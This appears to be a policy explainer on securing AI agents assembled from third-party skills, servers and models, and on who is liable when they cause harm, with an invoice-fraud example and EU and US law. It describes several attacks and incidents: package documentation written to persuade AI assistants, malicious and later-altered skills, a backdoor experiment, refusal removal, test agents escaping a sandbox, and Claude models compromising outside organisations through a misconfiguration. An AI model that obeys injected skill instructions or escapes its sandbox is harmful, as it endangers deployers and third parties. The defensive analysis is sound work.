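An internal catalogue is a company's own collection of approved extensions, and the company sets the harness to install only from it. The invoice company would review the three skills and then copy them into its catalogue. If a stranger later took over the hobbyist's GitHub repository, the company's agent would keep using the reviewed copy.

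The catalogue should also include ordinary software packages, because agents install those too. Vuksan describes an attack in which a coding agent built on a Claude model added a malicious package to a cryptocurrency trading project. ReversingLabs attributes the attack to a North Korean group. The attackers had written the package's documentation to convince AI assistants more than human developers.

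Reviewers shouldn't rely on descriptions either. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) cites a study of 10,240 MCP servers in which about 13% could do something high-risk that their documentation didn't mention.

Badhe and colleagues tested an automatic entry check on 35 malicious skills and 10 harmless ones. Fixed rules about signatures, hashes, versions and dangerous commands let through 52.9% of the malicious skills. When a language model also compared each skill's description with its instructions and permissions, only 7.9% got through. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of skills out of 35, so both are best treated as approximate. The combined check also rejected two of the ten harmless skills, both poorly documented.

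Cruder checks can make a catalogue useless. In another of their experiments, a filter looked for suspicious words, such as "http" or "secret", that appeared in a skill's instructions but not in its description. It rejected 158 of 177 harmless skills. Guo and colleagues ran a stricter audit on 2,500 skills from ClawHub, and over 90% of the most popular ones failed. A company that applied that standard would have few skills left to install, and staff might go back to installing skills on their own.

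A catalogue lets the company rewrite the descriptions its agent uses to choose skills. When Badhe and colleagues had a language model remove invented ratings and endorsements from skill descriptions, the agent picked the malicious skill in 8.7% of cases, down from 45.6%.

### Permissions and network access

Reviewers will miss some harmful skills, so the company should also limit what any skill can do. The extraction script needs to read invoice PDFs but doesn't need access to the payroll folder or the internet. The mail-and-files server could be allowed to email colleagues and suppliers already in the ledger, with a clerk's approval required for anyone else. If the hobbyist's skill instructed the agent to send every invoice to an outside address, the first message would be held for the clerk's approval.

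These limits work best in software that the model can't override. The monitor that Badhe and colleagues built, for example, blocked any file deletion that a person had not approved, and it stopped all 50 unauthorised deletions. It blocked 200 of 250 attacks overall, missing only those in which the model reworded confidential text. Because the test was scripted, it can't show how often such rules would interfere with real work.

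Limits can't stop an agent from misusing access it needs. If the supplier-query skill attaches the company's private tax notes to an email to Harrow Paper, the message goes out because the address is on the approved list. The company could prevent this by keeping the notes in a folder that the mail-and-files server can't open, but someone would have to anticipate the problem first.

### Isolation, and NVIDIA's platform

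A permission check inside the harness fails if an attacker takes over the harness. Isolation enforces limits from outside the harness by running the agent in a sandbox that the rest of the machine controls. The invoice company could use an ordinary container with access to two folders and a short list of network addresses.

NVIDIA launched a more elaborate version, the Open Agent Safety Platform, on 28 September 2026. Vuksan describes its two main parts, OpenShell and Sentry. OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox and applies the rules from outside the agent's process. Sentry monitors the agent from a separate processor, so an attacker who takes over the main computer can't switch Sentry off. More than 100 partners, including ReversingLabs, signed up at launch.

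Sentry depends on specific NVIDIA hardware, which a firm of 200 people is unlikely to own. Vuksan also points out that a rule can allow an agent to install a package but can't verify that the package is genuine. OpenAI's test agents got out through a permitted route of this kind.

A simple mistake can also leave a sandbox open. Vuksan recounts three incidents that Anthropic disclosed, in which Claude models compromised outside organisations during security tests because a wrong setting had left internet access on. The invoice company should therefore test its sandbox, for example with a harmless script that tries to open the payroll folder and contact an outside address. Both attempts should fail. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the settings.

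### Logging which model and skill acted

When something does go wrong, the company needs to know exactly what was running. A harness could write an entry like this for every tool call, here with shortened hashes:

```json
{"time": "2026-03-14T09:12:40Z",
 "model": "sha256:7be1...",
 "skills_loaded": ["invoice-extraction sha256:41c9...",
                   "supplier-query sha256:d02f..."],
 "tool": "send_email",
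 "recipient": "Harrow Paper Ltd",
 "approved_by": "not required"}
```

If researchers report in June that a version of the supplier-query skill is malicious, the company can search its logs for that version's hash and find every run that loaded it. A log that records only the skill's name wouldn't distinguish the bad version from the good ones. The log should also record which files each script opens and which servers it contacts, because the model's requests don't show this.

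The entry above doesn't show which skill caused the email, because the model had both skills and the invoice in its context. The company can narrow down the cause by saving the full context and rerunning the case without one of the skills, though a model may not behave the same way twice.

A full log also holds suppliers' bank details and whatever else passed through the agent, so it needs as much protection as the accounts. The agent should not have permission to edit the log.

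### Reviewing changes without reviewing everything

The company needs a way to accept good updates and catch bad ones, rather than freezing its components forever. If it had pinned an old version of Claude Code, it would still have the Plugin4Shell flaw.

Badhe and colleagues tested a program that compares each new version of a skill with the old one. It checks for a different publisher, new permissions, new tools and unapproved outside packages, and measures how much the meaning of the instructions has changed. They gave it 100 malicious updates and 100 harmless ones, based on real skills. On its strict setting, it caught every malicious update but also flagged 37 harmless ones. On a looser setting, it still caught all 100 and flagged only five harmless ones. Each check took about 31 milliseconds.

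If each of the invoice company's six components has a 10% chance of changing in a given week, the company would see about 31 updates a year. If all the updates were harmless, the strict setting would cause about 12 unnecessary reviews and the looser one would cause one or two. A company with 200 extensions would see about 1,040 updates, leading to 385 unnecessary reviews under the strict setting and 52 under the looser one. Real false-alarm rates may be lower, because a language model had rewritten the harmless skills quite heavily for the test.

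The perfect detection rate came from large rewrites, so it may not hold for small changes. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, none of the updates with harmful new instructions scored above 0.46 for similarity to the old text, and the looser setting flagged anything below 0.70. One added line telling the agent to copy invoices to an outside address would leave most of the skill unchanged and could well score above 0.70. The permission check wouldn't catch it either if the skill already had permission to send email. For short skills, a person can read the changed lines, which takes little time at 31 updates a year.

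### Which failures each measure catches

| Measure | A failure it catches | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for agents | The sales team's unapproved coding agent | An agent on an employee's own laptop |
| Bill of materials | A newly reported flaw in a listed component | A base model that the supplier didn't disclose |
| Signatures and pinning | A file that someone altered after approval | A web page that the skill reads at run time |
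| Internal catalogue | A stranger's takeover of the hobbyist's repository | Two approved skills that do harm together |
| Permissions and network limits | A script that sends payroll data to an unknown address | Private notes in an email to an approved supplier |
| Isolation | A script that tries to read the rest of the server | Misuse of the files inside the sandbox |
| Logging | Past runs that used a skill now known to be malicious | Harm done before anyone reads the log |
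| Review after changes | An update that adds a new permission | New code on a remote server behind the same tool list |

AIR's web-page skill would have got past several of these measures. An inventory would have listed it correctly, a hash check would have found no change, a careful reviewer would probably have approved it, and there was no update to review. A network limit that allowed Google's address but not AIR's would have stopped it, unless a clerk had approved the unfamiliar address to get the job done. A small company that can't afford all eight measures should probably start with permissions and network limits, because they can limit what a harmful skill does even if nobody has recognised it as harmful.

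## Who is responsible when an agent built from many parties' components causes harm?

Suppose the invoice company limits its agent's network access but lets its skills update automatically. Users have complained that the hobbyist's invoice-extraction skill stops too often, so the hobbyist rewrites one line. When the bank details on an invoice differ from those on file, the agent now uses the details on the invoice instead of stopping to ask a person. A week later, a fraudster emails a copy of a genuine £4,180 invoice from Harrow Paper with a different account number. The agent enters the bill, the accounting software pays it that Friday, and the company discovers the fraud when Harrow Paper asks for its money.

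Nobody broke into the agent, and every component worked as its maker intended. The company still owes Harrow Paper £4,180, because paying a fraudster doesn't normally settle a debt. It could try to recover the money from the fraudster or from one of the component makers, but a claim against a maker would probably fail in both the EU and the United States.

### Many hands

Assigning responsibility for harm caused by software was already difficult before AI agents existed. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits four barriers to accountability that co-author Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher, described in 1996: many people contribute to a computer system, everyone expects bugs, people blame the machine, and software companies claim ownership of their programs without accepting liability for them.

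Much of the later research looked for the responsible people inside a single organisation. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that this is no longer enough, because separate organisations now control different parts of a system and none controls the whole. They call the point beyond which a participant can't see the "accountability horizon". The invoice company knows its consultancy and the name of the base model, but not who prepared the base model's training data. The hobbyist can't see who has installed the skill.

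Cobbe and colleagues wrote mainly about AI services that a provider runs for its customers. A company that downloads its components has more control than those customers, but it may not know any more about what it is running.

People who make components often assume that somebody else will deal with the consequences. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers, who readily acknowledged possible harms but considered addressing them someone else's job, almost always outside their own team. One engineer, who had built translation demos from existing components, placed final responsibility with the client who deployed the service. A researcher compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer later turns the pipe into gun barrels. Interviews with 27 people can't show how common this attitude is. The hobbyist,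 though, could just as sincerely say that responsibility lies with a company that pays invoices without a human check.

The deployer may also be unaware of the risks it has taken on. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons: suppliers keep what they know confidential, suppliers may not realise they have created a risk, and some risks appear only when components work together. The fraud is an example of the third, because the rewritten line would have done little harm at a company where a clerk approves every payment.

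### What each party knew, controlled and promised

The promises below are typical, but real terms vary. The hosting company would be involved only if the invoice company had rented its model.

| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | What it promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | The model's general weaknesses | Training and release | Nothing |
| Consultancy | That the model would read invoices | Fine-tuning | A model that reads invoices accurately |
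| Hosting company | That an account was sending it invoices | Which version ran | That the service would be available |
| Harness maintainers | That skills change an agent's behaviour | Whether updates are automatic by default | Nothing |
| Accounting vendor | That fraudsters send false bank details | Whether a new account number triggers a check | That the server would enter bills correctly |
| Mail-and-files developer | Nothing about this invoice | How the server delivers email | Nothing |
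| Hobbyist | That the new line removed a check | The text of the skill | Nothing |
| Marketplace | That the skill had changed | Whether to list the new version | At most, that it had scanned the skill |
| Invoice company | That it paid bills automatically | Permissions, updates and payments | To pay Harrow Paper |

The hobbyist knew that the check was gone but didn't know that anyone relied on it to stop a payment. The company was paying bills automatically and didn't know that the check was gone. Anyone who had known both facts could have predicted the fraud.

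Some parties could have done more than they promised. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, from a 2024 workshop, notes that a company that hosts models for its users may be able to monitor them much as an application developer can. But a hosting company would have seen only an ordinary invoice and an ordinary request to enter a bill. The accounting vendor was better placed because it could have held any payment to a new account.

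The "nothing" entries reflect common open-source licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which provide software "as is" and exclude liability as far as the law allows. Cobbe and colleagues criticise large providers that keep the right to change or withdraw a service while disclaiming responsibility for what happens through it. That criticism applies less to the hobbyist, who earned nothing from the skill and might never have published it if every user could sue.

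A disclaimer also affects only the people who accept it. Harrow Paper never agreed to the hobbyist's licence, so the licence can't take away any claim Harrow Paper has against the hobbyist. But Harrow Paper doesn't need such a claim, because it can demand payment from the company.

The company has contracts with the consultancy and the accounting vendor, and both firms did what they had agreed to do. The model read the false account number accurately, and the server entered it correctly. Unless one contract also required a check on changed bank details, the company has no obvious claim against either firm.

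### What the EU's AI Act requires

Suppose the invoice company is in Ireland and pays Harrow Paper, a British supplier, in pounds. The AI Act sets safety duties that authorities can enforce with fines, but it doesn't give the company a way to recover its £4,180. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as amended this summer.

The developer of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases the model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and information about its architecture and use, is exempt from the first two duties. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which include those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must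 also test for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents. For a smaller open model, the consultancy may therefore have no right to the documentation that a closed model's developer would have to supply.

Someone who modifies a model can legally become its provider. Under European Commission guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The consultancy's work on old invoices would have used a tiny fraction of that. But if Anysphere's further training of Composer 2 used three times as much computing as the base model, as its vice president said, it used nine times the threshold amount. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the guidelines aren't binding, so a court could set a different threshold.

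Most of the Act's duties for complete AI systems apply only to "high-risk" uses, and whether an agent is high-risk depends on its purpose. Nannini and colleagues classify an invoice-processing agent as high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness. If the company later has its agent decide which self-employed customers may take 60 days to pay, that could well count as judging individuals' creditworthiness. The company would then be the provider of a high-risk system, because it gave the agent its new purpose, and would be responsible for the system's risk management, accuracy, logging and human oversight.

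Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft Act for placing production duties on companies that could never fulfil them, which might tempt those companies to pretend to comply. The final Act partly addresses this by requiring suppliers of components for a high-risk system to give its provider the necessary information and help under a written agreement. But people who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The accounting vendor would therefore have to help the company, but the hobbyist and the harness volunteers would not.

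None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The Omnibus's preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

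From then on, a company that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. The Act currently requires much less of the invoice company. It must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus softened this duty, which was previously to ensure that staff had that understanding. If the company counts as the provider of an agent it assembled, it must also make sure that people who deal with the agent know it is an AI, unless that is obvious.

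Data protection law is stricter with deployers. Nannini and colleagues cite a February 2026 warning from the Dutch data protection authority that an organisation remains fully accountable for the risks of the autonomous agents it uses. If the agent had leaked a self-employed supplier's bank details, the company could not have answered the regulator by blaming the hobbyist.

### Product liability in the EU from December 2026

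The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A May 2026 correction changed this from "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on the 9th covered by neither the new directive nor the old law.

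The law firm Reed Smith notes that member states must pass national laws by 9 December, but another firm, Faegre Drinker, reported in June that many were not making progress. The new rules may therefore not yet be in place in a claimant's country.

The Directive wouldn't help the invoice company in any case. Only people can claim under it, not companies, and only for death, injury, psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the loss of data that isn't used for work. The explanatory recitals in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) add that purely financial loss is not enough by itself. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a client who loses money because a financial agent relied on stale data, and call this strict liability. That looks wrong given the recitals, although the client might have a claim under contract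 or national law.

Suppose instead that the hobbyist's update contains a badly written script that deletes an employee's family photos from a laptop, and there is no backup. The employee is a person who has lost private data, so the Directive could apply. Whether each party is liable depends largely on whether it acted commercially:

| Party | Could the employee claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|
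| Hobbyist | No, if the skill is open-source and non-commercial |
| Harness volunteers | No, for the same reason |
| A business selling a ready-made agent that includes the skill | Yes, even though the hobbyist is exempt |
| A business whose harness merely accepts other people's skills | Probably not for the skill itself |
| Marketplace | Probably not, if it only lists free skills from hobbyists |
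| Invoice company | Possibly, as the manufacturer of its own agent |

A free download can still be commercial. The publisher of money-radar charged nothing for the skill but earned referral fees, so a court might well treat the skill as commercial. Under the recitals, software also counts as commercial if users provide personal data in exchange for it, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

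The difference between the two harness businesses comes from the Directive's idea of "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer is responsible for another party's component if it supplies that component or consents to someone adding it. Simply making it possible to add components, or recommending certain brands, does not count as consent. A company that sells an agent might therefore reduce its liability by shipping the agent without skills and letting customers choose their own. Those customers would get less protection, even if most installed the same skills from the same marketplace.

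The last row may surprise the invoice company, because the Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A company that assembles an agent from free parts could therefore be liable to its own employee, though a court would have to decide whether connecting other people's components amounts to developing a product. If it does, the company couldn't use a contract to exclude that liability.

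A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product's release. It loses that defence if the defect came from an update within its control, or from the lack of an update necessary for safety. Control includes the ability to supply updates. The accounting vendor clearly has control, because it can change its server at any time. It is less clear whether the developer of an open-weight model does, because it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

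The Directive also leaves open whether a skill is a product. Software is a product, but information is not, and the recitals exclude the content of files such as e-books and "the mere source code of software". A script that deletes photos looks like software, but a SKILL.md file is harder to classify because it is plain English that an agent acts on. If courts treat such files as information, a commercial publisher could avoid strict liability for a dangerous instruction by writing it in prose.

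### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on who pays when an agent causes harm. Liability depends mostly on negligence, product liability and contract law, which differs from state to state.

To win a negligence claim, the company would have to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and caused its loss. A common way to think about reasonable care comes from the judge Learned Hand, who suggested in 1947 that a party is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

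B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose suppliers change their bank details 20 times a year, and a clerk needs ten minutes to phone and confirm each change. At £30 an hour, this costs about £100 a year. If skipping the calls leads to one fraud of £4,180 every ten years, the expected loss is 0.1 × £4,180, or £418 a year. The company was careless by this test, and in most states its carelessness would reduce or defeat its claim against anyone else.

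A bigger obstacle for the company is that courts in many states don't let a business use negligence or product liability to recover a purely financial loss, and expect it to rely on its contracts instead. American law generally enforces clear "as is" terms between businesses, so the company would probably bear the loss, as in Europe.

No American court seems to have decided a case about harm from a skill or an MCP server, but several older rulings are relevant. *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018) concerned almost the same fraud without any AI. A thief broke into a car dealer's email account and sent a buyer new bank details, and the buyer wired the thief about $736,000. A federal appeals court sent the case back for a trial on which side had been in the best position to prevent the fraud. If the fraudster had copied the invoice after breaking into Harrow Paper's email, the invoice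 company could argue that Harrow Paper should share the loss. Otherwise the invoice company would have little basis for that argument, because it had the old account number on file.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is more relevant to suppliers of components. A mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbot. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let her pursue a claim that the app was a defective product, and a claim against Google as the supplier of a component. The parties later agreed to settle, so neither claim was tested at trial. The case also concerned a death rather than a financial loss, and the mother alleged that Google had helped integrate its technology into the app, which is much more than a developer does by publishing weights and never hearing from the people who use them.

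In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a company whose software screens job applicants could count as the employers' agent under discrimination law. "Agent" here has the older legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf. The judge let the case continue but did not decide whether the software discriminated. The ruling suggests that a vendor that performs a customer's task may share the customer's legal duties, which would matter more to paid suppliers than to hobbyists.

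Some scholars argue for liability without fault, which does not require finding a careless party. On Jotwell, a site where academics discuss new legal scholarship, a review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper notes that the problem of many hands has already prompted such arguments.

### Proving what happened

Legal liability and the ability to reconstruct events are separate problems. The company might prove exactly which line caused the loss and still have nobody to sue, or it might have to pay Harrow Paper without ever finding out what went wrong.

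Even with good logs, the cause of the payment isn't as obvious as it looks. The old line told the model to stop, but a model sometimes ignores an instruction. Suppose the company saved the old skill and the full context of the original run, and reruns the fraudulent invoice 20 times with each version of the skill. The agent accepts the new account number in 3 runs with the old skill and in 19 with the new one. If these rates are typical, the share of such payments that the update is responsible for is:

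(0.95 − 0.15) / 0.95 ≈ 0.84

On this evidence the update was probably the cause, since 84% is well above the "more likely than not" standard that American civil courts use. But twenty runs is a small sample, and the hobbyist's lawyer would point out that the company's agent sometimes paid fraudsters before the update too.

Asking the model why it accepted the account number wouldn't settle the matter. Reed and colleagues warn that a language model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't necessarily reflect how it reached its decision.

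Records are even harder to get from other parties. The company can save its own logs, but only the accounting vendor knows whether its server changed that week, and the hobbyist may have deleted the complaints that led to the rewrite. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have documented few of the relationships between organisations in these chains, so an investigator may not know whom to ask.

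The new EU Directive makes it easier for people who qualify to prove their claims. If the employee with the lost photos presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't. The court must also presume a defect if the law required the product to keep logs and it had no way to keep them. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the employee may only need to show that the product was likely to be defective, or that the defect was likely to have caused the loss. The defendant can still rebut these presumptions. The invoice company gets none of this help in recovering its own £4,180.

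### Does responsibility follow control?

In dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, the founder of the open-source web software Drupal proposes that model developers should answer for training and release, distributors for provenance and file integrity, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. He describes himself as firmly in favour of open weights, and his rule tends to move responsibility away from the people who publish models. Still, it sensibly holds the company responsible in the fraud case, because the company decided that its agent could pay a new account without anyone's approval, and nobody else could have changed that setting.

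The rule is harder to apply when a deployer has access to a component but lacks the skill to inspect it. A clerk at the invoice company who read the rewritten line would have understood it at once, but finding a bug in `extract.py` takes a programmer, and even an expert might not find a backdoor in the weights. Access alone can't be enough to establish control, because it would make the company equally responsible for all three.

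Reed and colleagues cite an argument by the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor that accountability makes sense only if the same party has both knowledge and the ability to control. Taken literally, this would let the company avoid responsibility by never reading anything it installed. Courts usually avoid this problem by asking what a reasonable business in the same position would have known and done. A firm of 200 people that gives software access to its payments can reasonably be expected to read a short text file, or to pay someone to review a short script, but not to analyse billions of weights.

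The company can control what a component is allowed to do without controlling the component itself. It can require a clerk's approval before the agent pays a new account, even if it doesn't understand the model, the script or the skill. It seems fair to hold the company responsible for not requiring that approval, whichever component failed, including the model.

That reasoning doesn't cover harm that no sensible limit would have prevented. Suppose the consultancy bought poisoned training data, and the fine-tuned model occasionally emails one supplier's bank details to another. The agent needs access to bank details and permission to email suppliers, so the company's limits wouldn't block the message. The company had the weights, but the consultancy chose the data, sold its expertise and was much better placed to test the result. The consultancy should bear most of the responsibility, and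 a well-written contract would reflect that. If the fault was already in the free base model, the company would have no such contract.

The supplier whose details leaked controlled none of this. Reed and colleagues call such a person the "recipient", someone who experiences an AI's action but had no part in producing it. They would hold the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible, and those who supplied it responsible according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Microsoft funded their research, although the proposal would put more responsibility on companies like Microsoft. The main advantage for the recipient is having one obvious party to hold to account. The invoice company chose the components and benefits from the agent. It is therefore fairer for the company to pay first and then try to recover its loss from the makers than for the supplier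 to have to work out which of them was at fault.

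## Should rules apply to the model, the extension or the deployment?

If the invoice company has to pay for its agent's mistakes, it has a good reason to prevent them. But the threat of having to pay doesn't deter a criminal who runs an open model in secret, and it has little effect on a hobbyist who gives skills away. Governments, companies and researchers have therefore proposed rules that would apply before anyone is harmed. They disagree about whether the rules should apply to the developer who publishes a model's weights, the marketplace that lists a skill, or the deployer who puts the agent to work. Some American politicians also want stricter rules for models from China.

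Three problems are useful tests for each proposal. Anysphere launched Composer 2 without naming its Chinese base model, Kimi K2.5. AIR got a skill past every scanner it tried, then changed the web page that the skill directed agents to follow. And an attacker can run an open model on private hardware, where no provider can see it.

| Rule | Composer 2's undisclosed base model | AIR's skill | An attacker with a private copy |
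|---|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | No effect | No effect | Helps only if a failed test keeps the weights private |
| Leave weights open and regulate use | Reveals it, if sellers must name the base model | Limits the damage | No effect |
| Restrict Chinese models | Reveals or prevents it, if sellers are honest | No effect | No effect |
| Make marketplaces vet skills | No effect | Might stop it, if checks continue after listing | No effect |

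### Testing models before release

Özcan and colleagues want a model's release to depend on how dangerous it proves in testing. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer would give the weights only to verified researchers, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Other people could use the model in a restricted environment without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues don't trust licences to prevent misuse, because people allegedly used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes that the licence forbade.

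They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, so most of the world couldn't use them. The invoice company's consultancy isn't a research institution, so it would presumably lose access to the strongest models early, though it could still read invoices with a weaker one.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also supports mandatory testing but opposes a ban on open weights. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be tested before release for cyber and biological risks and for signs that it pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

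An open model needs a harder test than a closed one. Anthropic's researchers removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400, so a test of the published version would be weak evidence of what an attacker could do with it. Testers would first have to remove the safeguards and give the model a search tool, which can supply knowledge that the developer filtered out of the training data. In a June essay quoted by Coin Insider, Amodei wanted unsafe releases "blocked or reversed", but the release of open weights can only be blocked, so testers would have to do all this before release.

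Anthropic can afford such tests and sells models that compete with open ones. The founder of Drupal warns on dri.es that rules only the largest laboratories can meet might protect those laboratories from competition without making anyone safer. Amodei's exemption addresses this concern for laboratories that train weak models, but not for a small laboratory that trains a strong one.

The Drupal founder would let a government block a model's release only if it was clear that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other tools, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than move it to another country. By catastrophic he means mass casualties or something comparable, not ordinary fraud. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model met this standard, though he expected one eventually would.

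His second question raises a serious problem for any country that acts alone. On Raschka's index, Amazon's Ergo was the best American open-weight model in early December, but it trailed China's Kimi K3.1 Pro by almost three months. If the United States had blocked Ergo, an attacker could have downloaded the stronger Chinese model instead. An American release rule would therefore be most useful when applied to an American model that was ahead of every foreign open model, and no American open model is currently ahead.

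### Keeping weights open and regulating use

On 24 July 2026 a coalition of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands, in ways that outsiders can't detect. If everyone relies on a few closed models, one failure affects many people, and a few companies control a critical technology. Something similar happened in June, when a government order cut off all of Anthropic's customers from Fable 5 at once.

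Microsoft says more than 270 companies and organisations signed before it closed the list. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, notes that Anthropic did not sign. Many signatories have an obvious interest in open weights. For example, Fireworks rents out open models, and DoorDash runs 25 Chinese model families. But OpenAI and Google, which both sell closed models, also signed.

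The signatories ask the government to expand access to computing for startups and researchers, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They want protections to address "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when people can repair the harm, but risky for open weights, because the developer can't withdraw a model after releasing it. The signatories concede that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they don't propose a way to trace them, which Cursor's customers needed.

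The coalition and Amodei disagree mainly about whether open models help defenders more than attackers. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that more people looking for flaws will find and fix more of them. Amodei doubts that this always favours defenders. He worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Both may be right about different fields, because a software company can sometimes fix a flaw within hours, but nobody can stop a pandemic that quickly.

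Rules could instead regulate use. The Drupal founder compares AI with cars. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet safety standards, drivers pass a test, and a bar can lose its licence. An equivalent rule for agents could require a person's approval before an agent pays a new bank account, which would have prevented the invoice company's loss. A limit on which websites an agent can contact would have contained AIR's skill.

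These rules do nothing to stop someone who has decided to break the law. They can also become expensive if regulators write them for banks and apply them to everyone. A firm of 200 people can manage one approval step for payments, but it would struggle with a yearly audit of every agent its staff use.

NTIA, the American agency that advises the president on telecommunications, earlier recommended a middle position. It wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence about specific risks, be ready to act quickly, and keep the option of restricting open weights later. This is more cautious than the coalition's position because it requires someone to watch for problems, but it has the same weakness, since a later restriction can't recall earlier releases.

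### Restricting Chinese models

The November 2026 joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee groups its recommendations under five headings, including "Know What Is Running" and "Build the American Alternative". Smalley counts 12 recommendations. Besides the provenance standard and the AI bill of materials, they include systematic evaluation of Chinese models and a ban on using them for sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and in federal contract work.

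The committees mainly argue for acting early, because they expect AI models to be even harder to remove than equipment from the Chinese makers Huawei and ZTE. Congress received a warning about the two companies in 2012, but small carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

The Trump administration has considered a milder measure, which would make companies say on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Officials wanted to discourage such use without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Airbnb, which the measure would affect, said that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that it uses Chinese ones only through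 American service providers.

Such a rule would have required Anysphere to name Kimi K2.5 on launch day, and Cursor's customers could have decided for themselves. It would work less well further along the supply chain. If the invoice company's consultancy had merged its model with a stranger's, both firms might be unaware that part of the merged model came from China, so an honest declaration could be wrong. The government has had trouble here too. Reuters reported in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations, even though the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

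That accusation concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In a September 2026 advisory, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, also accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models through resellers and other routes, "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies infer this awareness and present no direct evidence of state direction. Some details are also disputed. The agencies say that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted on the law and policy site Just Security, thinks the timing makes any effect from Fable 5 unlikely.

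The House committees drew on this advisory, but it only weakly supports restricting what deployers use. It describes how Chinese companies trained their models, and a model developed through misconduct can still process invoices safely. The agencies direct their advice to American AI companies, urging them to detect suspicious accounts, share information and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive.

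Altering answers could make it harder for honest deployers to know what they are running. SecureWorld explains that the provider would not tell the account holder about the change, and that it is difficult to tell a distiller from a heavy legitimate user. A deployer who sends a hosted model thousands of short prompts to check its identity might look like a distiller. The provider might then alter the answers, and the check would fail even though the model was genuine.

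Few people defend a full ban, even among those worried about Chinese models. Another article on Just Security calls the current situation untenable but predicts that a ban would fail, because nobody can recall weights that have been downloaded. The attacker in the South Korean case would have ignored a ban on business use, and Amodei argues that such a ban would miss the people he worries about, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

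Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Clarke and colleagues, for example, ran their main backdoor experiment on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. A ban on Chinese models that covered research would have made it harder to discover a danger that also affects American models.

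A ban limited to government contracts and critical infrastructure would cost much less. But it would need a clear line between sensitive and ordinary uses, and the second Just Security article warns that code written for a startup may later end up with a defence contractor. The rule would have to specify whether a contractor may use a program that Composer 2 helped write two years earlier.

### Does the risk come from China or from open weights?

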